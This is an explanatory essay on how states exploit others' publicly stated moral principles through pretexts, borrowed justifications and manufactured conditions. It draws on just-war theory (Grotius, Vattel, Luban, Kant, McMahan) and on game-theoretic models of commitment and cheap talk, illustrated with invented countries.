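# How adversaries exploit publicly stated moral principles, and what commitment devices change

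## What exploiting a stated principle means, and the game theory needed to study it

People and governments often announce general moral principles, such as when force is allowed, which weapons nobody should use, and whom one must protect. Anyone can then cite the principle, including people its author would oppose, and an opponent can plan around the author's habit of obeying it. Exploiting a stated principle means gaining an advantage in ways like these from another party's public moral position. Lawyers have argued about the problem for centuries, mostly in connection with war. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to study whether people can prevent the exploitation by binding themselves in advance, for example by renouncing violence altogether, promising restraint for as long as others show it, or joining a shared public pledge.

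In an invented case, the government of Arland declares, with massacres in mind, that a state may use force to stop a grave wrong that nobody else will stop. Another state, Bermark, has for decades claimed a border province of its neighbour Corvia. When Corvian police shoot demonstrators in the province and no other government reacts, Bermark's army crosses the border. Its foreign minister defends the invasion at the United Nations by reading Arland's declaration aloud, and a year later Bermark annexes the province. Arland never wanted this invasion, but to object, it must first explain why its declaration does not cover the case.

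### Borrowed justification: the liar and the believer

The foreign minister's speech is a *borrowed justification*, meaning that it defends an act by citing a principle someone else has endorsed, even though the endorser would reject the act. The term applies whether or not the minister is sincere.

If Bermark's ministers want the province and care nothing for the demonstrators, the declaration is a *pretext*, a stated reason that is not the speaker's real reason for acting. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625), in *On the Unjust Causes of War*, a chapter of his treatise on the law of war, credited this distinction to the Greek historian Polybius. Alexander the Great said that he attacked Persia to avenge old wrongs against the Greeks, but according to Grotius he wanted wealth and dominion. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel (1758), in *Of War*, added that a true and well-founded reason can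 still be a pretext if it is too slight to warrant a war and a ruler uses it to cover his ambition. His example is Tsar Peter I, whose stated reasons for fighting Sweden included not having received sufficient honours on his way through Riga. Checking the facts will therefore not always expose a pretext, and Bermark's declaration could be one even though the Corvian police did shoot.

Or perhaps the ministers are sincere. They may have trusted a report from their intelligence service that hundreds had died. They may also have a different grievance, and see the shootings as only the latest instance of a grave wrong, Corvian rule over the province. Vattel accepted that both sides in a doubtful quarrel may be "candid and sincere", and that a ruler is not to blame for an unjust war if he acts from an error he could not have overcome.

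Some evidence suggests that rulers did not write their justifications for war purely for show. In *War Manifestos*, Hathaway, Holste and colleagues (2018) studied the public documents in which sovereigns set out their legal reasons for war between 1492 and 1945. They argue that one purpose was to settle the sovereign's conscience. Catholic kings answered to a confessor, and moral theologians considered waging an unjust war a mortal sin. This is weak evidence about any particular war, though, because a king who needed a clear conscience also had a reason to persuade himself that his war was just.

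The difference between the liar and the believer matters because remedies against lying do not stop the believer. Leaked cabinet minutes would expose a liar, but they would show that a believer was genuinely alarmed. An inspection might correct the believer about the number of dead, but it could not settle whether Corvian rule is a grave wrong. Penalties for false statements do not deter the believer, who never knowingly makes one. A remedy that takes the judgment away from Bermark might work, such as a much narrower declaration or an outside body that rules on each case.

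Real rulers often fall between the two. When Elizabeth I of England sent help to the Dutch in 1585, she announced that she was protecting an oppressed people from Spain. She also feared what a Spanish reconquest would do to the balance of power, and Hathaway and colleagues point out that she gave this as a reason in the same declaration. A bad motive alone does not settle the matter either. Grotius and Vattel both held that a war fought on just grounds does not become unjust because those who wage it have selfish aims. If Bermark had stopped a massacre and gone home, Arland might have had no complaint, even if Bermark's ministers had wanted only praise.

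### Exploited compliance and manufactured conditions

An opponent can benefit from a principle without citing it. Suppose Arland does send troops to help Corvia, and Arland's army refuses to fire on hospitals. Bermark then parks its artillery beside hospitals. This is *exploited compliance*, gaining an advantage because an opponent keeps to its own principle. Bermark only needs to be confident that Arland will obey.

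Ford (2024), in *The Weaponization of Integrity*, describes such conduct as taking advantage of another party's "ethically-driven unwillingness to respond in like manner". Ford writes openly from the American side, and the exploiters in his examples are almost all adversaries of the United States and its allies. He accuses Hamas of hiding military facilities beneath hospitals in Gaza so that Israel must either hold its fire or take the blame for civilian deaths. Another example is Russia, which developed and deployed a cruise missile in breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while the United States stayed in the treaty for most of a decade. The missile case is harder to interpret because, although Russia gained time, American scruples are only one possible reason for the delay. Disputes with allies or over the intelligence could also have caused it. Ford adds that the tactic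 works only when the two sides care unequally about the rule.

Vattel addressed this danger in *Of a Nation Considered in Its Relation to Others*, an earlier book of the same treatise, where he wrote that natural law cannot condemn the good to become "the dupes and prey of the wicked". He concluded that a nation owes others no help that would probably become destructive to itself. This exception to the duties of humanity protects the dutiful nation but also makes its conduct harder to predict.

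With *manufactured conditions*, someone brings about the circumstances in which another party's principle requires it to act. Suppose rebels in Corvia cannot win alone, so they ambush police patrols, expecting reprisals savage enough to bring in Arland under its own declaration. The reprisals that follow are a real and grave wrong, and Arland's government is sincere in responding to them. Vattel worried about a similar case. He held that any foreign power may help a people who have risen against a tyrant and ask for aid, but he immediately forbade governments to make "a handle" of the rule by inviting obedient subjects to revolt. A government that did this would create the condition for its own intervention, so it would both manufacture the condition and borrow the justification.

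An endorser's exposure depends on whether it acts on the principle it states. If Arland were hypocritical and never sent soldiers anywhere, the rebels could not provoke it into intervening and Bermark's gunners could not use its scruples as protection, but Bermark's foreign minister could still quote its stated principle.

### Grotius and Vattel on the abuse of a right

The best-known early exchange on borrowed justification concerns war on behalf of another ruler's subjects. Grotius started from the premise that a ruler may enforce "not merely his own right but also that of another", as Neff (2013) translates it in *On the causes of undertaking war on behalf of others*, a modern edition of the chapter. In an older abridged translation, *The Causes of Undertaking War for Others*, he then argues that each sovereign is normally the supreme judge in his own kingdom, but loses that protection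 if he drives his people to despair by unheard-of cruelties. His subjects may still owe him allegiance that bars them from taking up arms. That allegiance binds only them, so an outsider can act in their place, much as a guardian brings a lawsuit for a ward.

Grotius anticipated the objection that ambitious rulers would use the rescue of the oppressed as cover, and he conceded that they often do. He replied that a right does not vanish because wicked men abuse it. Pirates sail the sea and robbers carry swords, yet sailing and swords remain lawful. Vattel objected that Grotius had let in the fanatics, with all the destruction they bring, and that the doctrine also "furnishes ambition with numberless pretexts". Elsewhere in the same book he wrote, "Every madman will fancy he is fighting in the cause of God". His objection to Grotius covers both the believer (the fanatic) and the liar (the ambitious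 man).

Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, quotes the two passages side by side in his notes, although he argues that legalising such interventions would tend to discourage wars with ulterior motives. The pairing makes the jurists look further apart than they were. Vattel was attacking a different claim by Grotius, that a sovereign may *punish* foreign nations for enormous offences against natural law, such as eating human flesh. Vattel largely agreed with Grotius about rescue, and even wrote that every brave man may justly exterminate monsters who rule as scourges of humanity. That sentence would be very useful to an ambitious neighbour, so Vattel's objection applies to his own doctrine too.

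Grotius and Vattel were also answering different questions. Grotius asked whether a right survives abuse, and it seems clear that it does. Vattel asked what happens once a respected author publishes the opinion. The comparison with pirates is weak for Vattel's question, because pirates can sail regardless of what jurists write about navigation, while Bermark's speech helps Bermark only if its listeners already accept the principle.

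Of the 332 manifestos that Hathaway and colleagues coded by the reasons given, 63 (19.0 percent) cited humanitarian protection, but only 12 (3.6 percent) made it the main reason. Rulers who cited it usually gave other reasons too, though the count cannot show which of them were lying.

Lawyers still raise Vattel's worry. The British Foreign Office, in a 1986 policy document that Goodman cites, reported that most legal opinion opposed a right of humanitarian intervention, partly because "the scope for abusing such a right argues strongly against its creation". The American jurist Oscar Schachter, whom Goodman also cites, concluded that other states should pardon an evidently necessary rescue but still refuse to write a rule permitting it. Bermark would then have no rule to quote, but an honest rescuer couldn't know beforehand whether other states would pardon it.

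### Games, threats and signals

In game theory, a *game* is a description of who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and how much each likes every possible outcome, expressed as a number called a payoff. In the table below, Bermark decides whether to invade Corvia, and Arland decides whether it would accept an invasion or resist it, for example with sanctions and weapons for Corvia. Each cell lists Bermark's payoff first and Arland's second.

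| | Arland would resist | Arland would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Bermark invades** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Bermark stays out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Bermark most wants an unopposed conquest and least wants a fight. Arland most wants peace. Once invaded, though, it prefers accepting the invasion to resisting, because resistance is expensive and its allies keep hearing Arland's own declaration quoted to them.

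A *best response* is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Arland would accept an invasion, Bermark's best response is to invade (3 against 1). If Arland would resist, Bermark's best response is to stay out (1 against 0). An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria. In one, Bermark invades and Arland accepts. In the other, Bermark stays out because Arland would resist, and Arland has no reason to drop that policy because it never has to carry out the threat.

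The peaceful equilibrium depends on Arland's threat to resist. But if Bermark invaded, Arland would get 0 from resisting and 1 from accepting, so it would accept. A threat or promise is *credible* when others expect the speaker to carry it out because doing so will be in the speaker's interest when the time comes. Arland's threat is not credible, so Bermark will invade if it can work this out.

Suppose that before the declaration Arland could have led a united coalition, so that resisting an invasion was worth 2 to it instead of 0. The threat was then credible, and Bermark did not invade. In this example, the declaration did harm by lowering that one payoff. Whether real declarations do this is an empirical question, and Vattel thought that publishing sound principles could have the opposite effect. He wrote that even rulers who dislike such principles must then keep "within some bounds"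 or lose their good name. In the table, that would lower Bermark's payoff from invading, and a low enough payoff would deter it whatever Arland did.

A *commitment device* is an arrangement made in advance that removes an option or attaches a penalty to it, so that others can predict what one will do. Arland could station soldiers in the Corvian province, so that any invasion would kill Arlanders and force its government to respond. This removes the right-hand column. Bermark now gets 0 from invading and 1 from staying out, so it stays out, and Arland gets 3 instead of 1. Arland gains by giving up a choice, an effect that the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the study of conflict. But everyone else can predict Arland's response too. Rebels who know that its garrison must respond to an attack can trigger that response by engineering one.

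So far both players know each other's payoffs. In the original story Arland does not know why Bermark invaded. Game theorists call a player's private motive or character its *type*, here sincere or opportunist, and call any act or statement from which others infer something they cannot observe a *signal*. The foreign minister's speech is *cheap talk*: it costs nothing to make and binds no one. An opportunist would give the same speech as a sincere rescuer, so a listener who thought the chances even beforehand should still think them even afterwards. (Cheap talk can inform when interests agree. Two people who want to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be.)

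To be more informative, a signal has to hurt the opportunist more than the rescuer. Bermark could hand the province to a neutral administration on the day its troops arrive. An opportunist would lose everything it came for by doing this, while a rescuer would lose little. But a believer that sees Corvian rule as the wrong it must correct might also refuse, for fear that the administrators would hand the province back, and Arland would then mistake it for a liar.

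*Reputation* is what others expect of a player based on its past conduct. If several other governments with old territorial claims are watching, Arland's answer to Bermark is evidence of how it will answer them, so the 0 for resisting leaves out some of the consequences. A fight that harms Arland now might spare it several later ones, depending on how many governments are watching and what they already believe about Arland.

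## Philosophical arguments for judging a principle by everyone who will use it

Arland wrote its declaration with massacres in mind and would presumably apply it with some care, but Bermark and many other governments would apply it too. Arland could judge the principle by the wars it would fight, or by all the wars that anyone would fight under it. Philosophers have debated this choice most closely in discussing *preventive war*, a war to remove a threat of attack that is not yet imminent. (A *pre-emptive* war answers an attack that is about to begin.) The topic became pressing in September 2002, when the administration of US President George W. Bush claimed a right to strike terrorists and hostile states before their threats had fully formed. The United States invaded Iraq six months later.

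### Luban's case against a general licence

In *Preventive War*, the American philosopher David Luban (2004) reduces the case for preventive war to two premises. The first is that the war would protect the state's own security, which is worth protecting, and the second is that fighting now would go better than fighting later. Both can be true of a particular war. Luban objects that if these premises entitle the United States to attack Iraq, they entitle any state to attack any rival about which it can make the same claims. He therefore imagines replacing the UN Charter's rules with a doctrine that lets every state start a war whenever striking early is better than waiting. The Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's approval only in defence against an armed attack.

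Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state who did not oppose war in general, had already warned in 2002 against making preventive war a principle for every nation to use. He pointed out that India and Pakistan would each acquire a right to attack the other. Luban adds that the principle would have applied to the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War whenever one of them had a temporary military advantage. He also lists other hostile pairs, such as Ethiopia and Eritrea, Israel and Syria, and North Korea and Japan.

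The extra wars would also be ones that governments are bad at judging. Reasonable people weigh distant risks differently, and people with a lot at stake seldom weigh them rationally. A rival's leaders may not themselves know what they will want in five years. Once the war has begun, nobody can find out whether the attack it was meant to prevent would have come.

The doctrine can also make rivals who never wanted a war more dangerous to each other. Suppose that Arland may invade Bermark based on a risk assessment that Bermark cannot predict. That makes Arland a threat to Bermark, so the doctrine now permits Bermark to strike Arland, which makes Bermark more of a threat to Arland. Luban borrows an image from Schelling, in which one man may have to shoot another in self-defence to stop the other from shooting him in self-defence.

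The argument so far assumes that governments are honest. Luban also expects some to exaggerate threats, as he thinks American leaders did over Iraq's weapons, but he gives less weight to this concern. A doctrine that led to too many wars when governments applied it sincerely would be bad even if none used it as a pretext.

Luban does not rule out every preventive war, because the 1930s seem to supply a counterexample. Hitler praised aggression in print, practised violence at home and rearmed, and a defender of prevention can plausibly say that Britain and France should have attacked him in 1935 or 1936. Luban therefore allows a first strike against a *rogue state*, by which he means a militaristic state with an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten others. He argues that such a state is almost certain to attack, even if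 no one can say when. Only the likely victim may use this exception. Iraq under Saddam Hussein looked to him like a rogue state, but its new weapons would have endangered Iran or perhaps Israel, so those countries might have had a case for war while the United States and Britain did not.

Luban narrows the exception further, each time by asking what else it would allow. A rival with a 10 percent chance of attacking in any given year has roughly an 80 percent chance of attacking at some point in 15 years. He does not count that attack as imminent, since the rival probably has no present intention of launching it. He also excludes threats to prosperity, because a doctrine that covered them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could cut off.

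Even so, somebody has to decide which states are rogues. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, recalls that the Bush administration cited Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its bellicose rhetoric, and that critics immediately noticed that all three charges also fitted the United States. Luban's criteria are somewhat stricter, but a North Korean official could easily, and perhaps sincerely, argue that the United States meets them. McMahan thinks most citizens of most countries assume that any threat they face is unjust and any threat they pose is just.

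### Whether anyone acts on a doctrine because someone else endorsed it

Luban's argument has a gap. He tests a rule by asking whether it would work well if most states followed it most of the time, but Arland wants to know what would happen if it endorsed the rule tomorrow. The answer to Luban's question helps Arland only if other states act on doctrines because someone has endorsed them, and Luban doubts that they do. He writes that states mostly go to war when they think it is in their interest, whatever theory of just war prevails. His defence is that the same complaint would count against every moral rule about war. That seems a fair defence of the test, but it does not help a government predict the consequences of publicly endorsing a rule.

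Suppose that twenty governments each have an old claim and a plausible threat to cite. If fifteen would never fight over their claim and four would fight with or without the doctrine, the doctrine changes the decision of only one. The only harm it does is that one war, however many of the other governments quote it. The government that changes its decision may sincerely believe the doctrine, or it may be an opportunist using it to keep its allies from objecting.

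The objection does not defeat the part of Luban's argument about the spiral of mutual fear. If Arland announces that it will strike on uncertain evidence, Bermark has reason to fear Arland whether or not Bermark accepts the doctrine. The harm comes from what Arland's rivals expect it to do, so it doesn't depend on anyone imitating Arland. But this part of the argument applies much better to a doctrine of prevention than to one of rescue, because a doctrine of rescue threatens only governments that massacre people or expect others to accuse them of it.

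### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant had made a similar point in 1795 in *Perpetual Peace*. He considered a state that fears a growing neighbour and wants to attack first, and argued that announcing this policy would bring about the evil the state feared.

The example illustrates a general test. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* quotes the test, under which actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is not compatible with their being made public". A *maxim* is the rule a person acts on. To apply the test, one imagines announcing the rule beforehand and asks whether the announcement would defeat the rule's purpose.

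If Bermark's ministers are lying, their maxim is to call a land grab a rescue whenever a neighbour's police misbehave. This fails Kant's test, because nobody would accept the excuse from a government that had announced the maxim. If the ministers are sincere, their maxim is to use force wherever Bermark sees a grave wrong. Announcing that would do little to undermine it, and the same is true of Arland's declaration, which is already public, so sincere ministers can pass the test. But passing doesn't show much about misuse, because the test concerns whether a policy still works when its author is open about it, not what other people will do with the policy once they have read it.

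### Korsgaard and the murderer at the door

Kant's ethics is also the standard example of a morality that a wicked opponent can exploit. In a 1797 essay, he maintained that a householder must answer truthfully even when a murderer at the door asks whether his intended victim is inside. In *The Right to Lie*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) asks whether strict principles leave good people powerless against such opponents. She describes exploited compliance well when she writes that the murderer "regards your integrity as a useful sort of predictability".

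Korsgaard's answer depends on two of Kant's formulations of the moral law. The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a maxim that could not be everyone's. She reads this as a practical test of whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in that situation did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because if everyone who needed money made such promises, no lender would believe them. The lie to the murderer passes if he conceals his purpose, as murderers normally would. He thinks the householder does not know he is a murderer, so even if everyone lied to murderers, he would have no reason to doubt her answer. The lie also passes the publicity test, because the householder could announce in advance that she will say whatever it takes to mislead murderers, and a murderer who thought she did not suspect him would still ask and believe her.

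The Formula of Humanity, which forbids using a person merely as a means, gives a different result. People cannot agree to a lie while it is deceiving them, so anyone who lies uses the hearer's reason as a tool. Korsgaard gives the two formulas different roles. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live by in everyday life, but it becomes a goal to work towards when living up to it would make someone a tool of evil. Even then, the Formula of Universal Law sets a limit that nobody may cross. She points out that Kant already thought about war this way. Under his laws of war, a state must fight in a way guided by the long-range aim of peace, but it need not adopt a pacifism that would make it easy prey.

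The permission to lie depends on the other party's methods, not his aims. Korsgaard sees this as a virtue in one respect, since it gives nobody permission to lie to people, or use violence on them, merely because their purposes are bad. A believer in Bermark who considers Corvian rule evil would not get permission from that alone. Korsgaard accepts the odd consequence that it may be permissible to lie to a philanthropist who disguises his search for deserving people as a survey. A more serious difficulty, at least for states, is that each side in a quarrel usually thinks the other has already lied or used force, so each would think it was permitted to lie.

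Announcing the policy also changes who comes to the door. Korsgaard observes in a footnote that a murderer who thinks the householder suspects him will look for his victim some other way instead of asking. He then loses the advantage the householder's honesty gave him.

Other readers of Kant dispute the argument. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids the lie too, which would remove the part of Korsgaard's scheme that permits it. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, argues that people should deal with evil through publicity rather than by sidestepping the moral law. Exposure can hurt a government that lies for years, but it's harder to see how it would help a householder who has only seconds to answer.

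### Equal rules for soldiers on both sides

Misuse is the normal case in the laws of war, because nearly every army thinks it is fighting for the just side. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the best-known modern book on the subject, holds that soldiers on both sides have an "equal right to kill", whichever government started the war. McMahan rejects this in *Laws of War*. A woman who defends herself against a robber does not give the robber a right to shoot her in self-defence, and McMahan sees no reason for morality to change because the conflict is larger. His basic thought, as he put it in a 2006 article, is that the means to an unjust end are hard to see as anything but wrongful, unless they also serve a just end that outweighs it.

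Some defenders of the moral equality of soldiers argue that soldiers consent to attack by enlisting, as boxers consent to punches. McMahan replies with the example of a young Pole who joins up to resist the Nazi invasion. He wears the uniform to uphold a convention that draws fire away from civilians, but doing so does not give the Germans permission to kill him. Others argue that anyone who threatens other people becomes a legitimate target, so soldiers on each side may kill those on the other. But by that reasoning an invading state would have the same right to defend itself as the state it invades, and under both morality and international law it does not.

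McMahan still wants the law to keep treating both sides alike, at least for now. Most soldiers on the unjust side believe their war is just, and most of those who have doubts will call it just and keep fighting. No authoritative court corrects them. If the law allowed only the just side to do something, both sides would do it. McMahan applies this reasoning even to killing civilians. He thinks it could occasionally be permissible to kill a civilian who bears heavy responsibility for an unjust war, but that a law allowing it would be disastrous. Unjust armies would probably use the permission more often than just ones, and just armies would use it more often than they should.

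McMahan thinks people discover morality but design law, and that they should design it with its likely users in mind. A law that leaves wrongful killings unpunished may be the one under which people commit the fewest serious wrongs, and he thinks legally permitting such a killing is very different from committing one. Walzer also supports equal treatment, but he has no gap between law and morality to explain here, because he thinks the soldiers' moral rights are already equal. Some consequentialists agree with him that law and morality coincide, because they think the morality of war consists of whichever rules work best.

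The disagreement affects what one should tell soldiers. A passage that the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes from McMahan's work warns that widespread belief in the innocence of ordinary soldiers makes it easier for them to fight without asking whether their war is just. Publicly affirming their equality may therefore restrain how armies fight while making it easier for an aggressor to raise one. McMahan would eventually like an impartial court to rule on wars while they are in progress, so that the law could safely favour one side. (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have proposed an outside check of a similar kind on preventive force.)

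### Whether a principle is true and whether to proclaim it

The obvious objection to judging a principle by its misuse is that misuse cannot make it false. Grotius had this in mind when he wrote about pirates and robbers, and McMahan agrees, even about preventive war. He imagines a patient who will be completely but temporarily paralysed, and whose enemy has made detailed plans to kill him during that time. The police do not believe the patient, and no other hospital can keep him alive. He seems justified in killing the enemy first. McMahan thinks a state could in principle be in the same position, but he expects that if people generally accepted preventive war, they would start unnecessary wars and give aggressors a pretext. On this view, misuse is a reason not to proclaim a principle, even if it is true.

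*Rule consequentialists* hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, so predictable misuse of a principle counts against the principle itself. Luban reasons this way about preventive war. If a doctrine would lead to endless wars once most states had adopted it, he takes that as a reason to think the doctrine mistaken.

People who separate whether a principle is true from whether it should be proclaimed may have to accept that one should sometimes act on a principle and keep quiet about it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this, and Bernard Williams condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in Consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick, arguing that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate.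 Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in Morality*, replies that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, finds that the usual arguments for such a requirement fail.

Arland can avoid most of this dispute, because a government can hardly invade a country in secret. Once its army has crossed a border to stop a massacre, everyone knows what Arland considers permissible, and Bermark can cite the precedent instead of the declaration. Arland can still choose how broadly to word its reasons, or it could state no rule and seek the kind of pardon that Schachter recommended.

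### Rescue for selfish reasons

The philosopher Frances Kamm has described a war that fits the principle perfectly except for its motive. Blum and Goldberg (2014) present her example in *War for the Wrong Reasons*. Germany begins a genocidal war against Norway. Weden, an invented country, attacks Germany and ends the genocide, but its leaders want cheap oil. They know their war will stop the killing and would not fight otherwise, but only because they need the rescue as a pretext to limit other states' anger. Kamm concludes that Weden acts permissibly, though not praiseworthily, so long as it kills no more civilians than a well-meaning rescuer would have killed as a side effect.

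Weden's stated reason is a pretext, but someone who endorses the principle and wants genocides stopped might not object to the war. If so, Weden has not borrowed the justification in the sense that Bermark has.

Blum and Goldberg, both lawyers, doubt that legal practice supports Kamm. They imagine a tennis player who sees a hated rival assaulting a stranger and uses the chance to smash the rival's ankle. The law might well excuse him, but perhaps only because judges and jurors cannot reliably tell whether he would have struck without a stranger to save. They also note that in Texas, a person who provokes an attack as a pretext for killing the attacker forfeits the right to plead self-defence. By the same reasoning, Weden would lose its justification if it had goaded Germany into the genocide. This rule would cover manufactured conditions, at least where someone could prove them.

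Outsiders would find it similarly hard to verify Kamm's condition that Weden would not have fought without a genocide to stop. A public rule would have to rely on things they can check, such as whether the killing ended, how many civilians died and who controls the oil. Such a rule would get selfish governments to do some good, but it would also tend to steer rescuers towards countries with oil.

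### The unilateralist's curse

A group can cause harm even when every member wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider such a group, in which any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is harmful, one member with a mistakenly positive estimate is enough to bring it about.

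Suppose a hundred governments are looking at a crisis in which Arland's principle does not justify force, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly judging that it does. The chance that all hundred judge correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 63 percent. In general, if N governments each err with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. (Luban's figure for a rival who might attack in any given year comes from the same formula, with years in place of governments.) With ten governments, the chance would be just under 10 percent. For it to be 5 percent with a hundred governments, each could err only about once in 1,950 such crises.

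These figures depend heavily on assuming that governments make mistakes independently. Governments share intelligence and read the same newspapers, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If they coincided perfectly, the chance of a wrongful war would fall to 1 percent, although in that 1 percent of cases all hundred governments would want to fight. Many governments also have no army that could reach the crisis. To find how much risk Arland's declaration adds, one would also have to subtract from the 63 percent the chance that somebody would have intervened without it.

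Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They could pool their evidence first, demand a larger expected benefit as the number of possible actors grows, or vote and obey the result even if they still disagree with it. Requiring unanimous consent would instead bias the group towards inaction. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members had an independent 10 percent chance of vetoing a justified rescue, the Council would block 41 percent of such rescues.

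Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the people who had access to the papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, uses this concession against them. They suggest that successes by people who acted alone may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Ellsberg's example is a weak guide to invasions, where one mistake can kill thousands of people.

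### Restraint as evidence about others

A government might hope that its own restraint is evidence of what others will do, even if they never hear of it. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a similar idea, which he called *superrationality*. If two people reason in the same way about the same problem, they will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best for both if both chose it.

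He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. In his version, two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors get $1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are $3 each and $1 each, so they should cooperate.

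Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players are not exactly alike. Let r be the chance that the other player cooperates if the first one does, and s the chance that the other cooperates if the first defects. Cooperating is then worth 3r on average, and defecting is worth 5s + 1(1 − s), or 1 + 4s. With r at 0.8 and s at 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. With r at 0.7 and s at 0.3, defecting is slightly better, at 2.2 against 2.1. If the two choices are unconnected, r equals s and defecting is always better.

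This might partly fill the gap in Luban's argument. Even if no government imitates Arland, others in a similar position may be reasoning the same way, and Arland's decision to claim a right of preventive war would then be evidence that they will claim it too. But many decision theorists reject the idea, because a choice that is only evidence of what others will do does not change what they do. The results of Hofstadter's game did not support the idea either, since fourteen of the twenty friends he invited to play defected.

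An aggressor is especially unlikely to reason superrationally. Bermark decides whether to invade by asking whether Arland will resist, not which policy would be best for all governments to share, so Arland's restraint is no evidence that Bermark will show restraint too. If Bermark is good at predicting Arland, Arland's restraint may even make an invasion more likely. Twenty like-minded governments could perhaps rely on one another in the way Hofstadter hoped, but that would not protect them from another government that reasoned differently.

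Philosophical argument can show that Arland should count the wars that other governments fight because of its declaration, including those they fight in good faith, but it can't show how many there are. If Bermark would have invaded with some other excuse, Arland's silence would not have prevented the invasion, and it might have discouraged a government that was ready to stop a real massacre.

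## Models of when a moral justification carries information

When Bermark's foreign minister reads Arland's declaration aloud at the United Nations, other governments have to decide whether to believe him without being able to see his motives. Game theorists have modeled what listeners can learn from such a speech and what would have to change for them to learn more.

One set of invented numbers can illustrate most of these models. A claimant is a state that invades a neighbour and says it is doing so to stop a grave wrong. Going by past cases, the audience thinks a claimant is sincere with probability 0.4 and an opportunist with probability 0.6. Invading is worth 8 to the sincere type, which wants to save lives, and 6 to the opportunist, which wants land. A state that does not invade gets 0. For now, sincere claimants are also right about the facts.

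Both types gain by acting and the speech is cheap talk, so both make it and the audience's belief stays at 0.4. Better wording does not help, because if audiences came to treat some phrase as a mark of sincerity, every opportunist would start using it.

Governments can feel obliged to justify their wars even when nobody learns anything from the justification. If every claimant gives one, an audience could reasonably conclude that a state that invades without one is an opportunist, or something worse.

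### Cheap talk when interests partly agree

Talk can be informative if the listener's mistakes would hurt the speaker. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a worker who knows her ability and an employer who does not. If she would be bored in an easy job when her ability is high, and overwhelmed in a hard job when it is low, she tells the employer the truth. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it regardless, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. The same is true of opportunists' moral claims, because opportunists want to be believed whether or not their claims are true.

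Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where speaker and listener want somewhat different things. For the simplest version, suppose there really is killing in Corvia and only Bermark knows how severe it is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Arland wants to give help that matches the severity, and Bermark always wants 0.1 more.

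Bermark cannot credibly report an exact figure. If Arland believed it, Bermark would add 0.1. If Arland then subtracted 0.1, Bermark would add 0.2, and so on. But Bermark can be credible if it uses only two vague words. If "limited" covers everything from 0 to 0.3 and "severe" everything from 0.3 to 1, Arland responds to each word with the average of its range, which is 0.15 for "limited" and 0.65 for "severe". If the true severity is 0.2, Bermark would like help of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. Its only possible exaggeration, "severe", would bring too much help, so it tells the truth. The dividing line is 0.3 because at that severity Bermark wants help of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses.

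In general, if Bermark wants b more than Arland does, the line between the two words falls at 0.5 − 2b. As b grows, "limited" covers less, and once b reaches 0.25 it covers nothing and Arland ignores whatever Bermark says. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally that listeners can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

An ally that exaggerates a little can therefore still inform Arland, but an opportunist cannot if it wants Arland to stand aside whether or not there is a massacre. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) lists this among the cases where no message is informative, because the listener has two possible responses and the speaker always wants the same one.

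Lying may carry some penalty. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to Sobel and Crawford's model. If the penalty for Bermark's ministers were 7, through guilt or scandal, an opportunist would stay at home when the prize was 6. It is hard to know how large the penalty is for a government that has already decided to seize a province.

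Evidence differs from talk because what a speaker can show depends on what is true. A state can photograph mass graves only if there are some. It can still hide evidence that hurts its case, but a listener who knows that a real rescuer would have photographs can draw a conclusion from their absence. This works much better for events than for motives, which can't be shown directly.

### Costly signals

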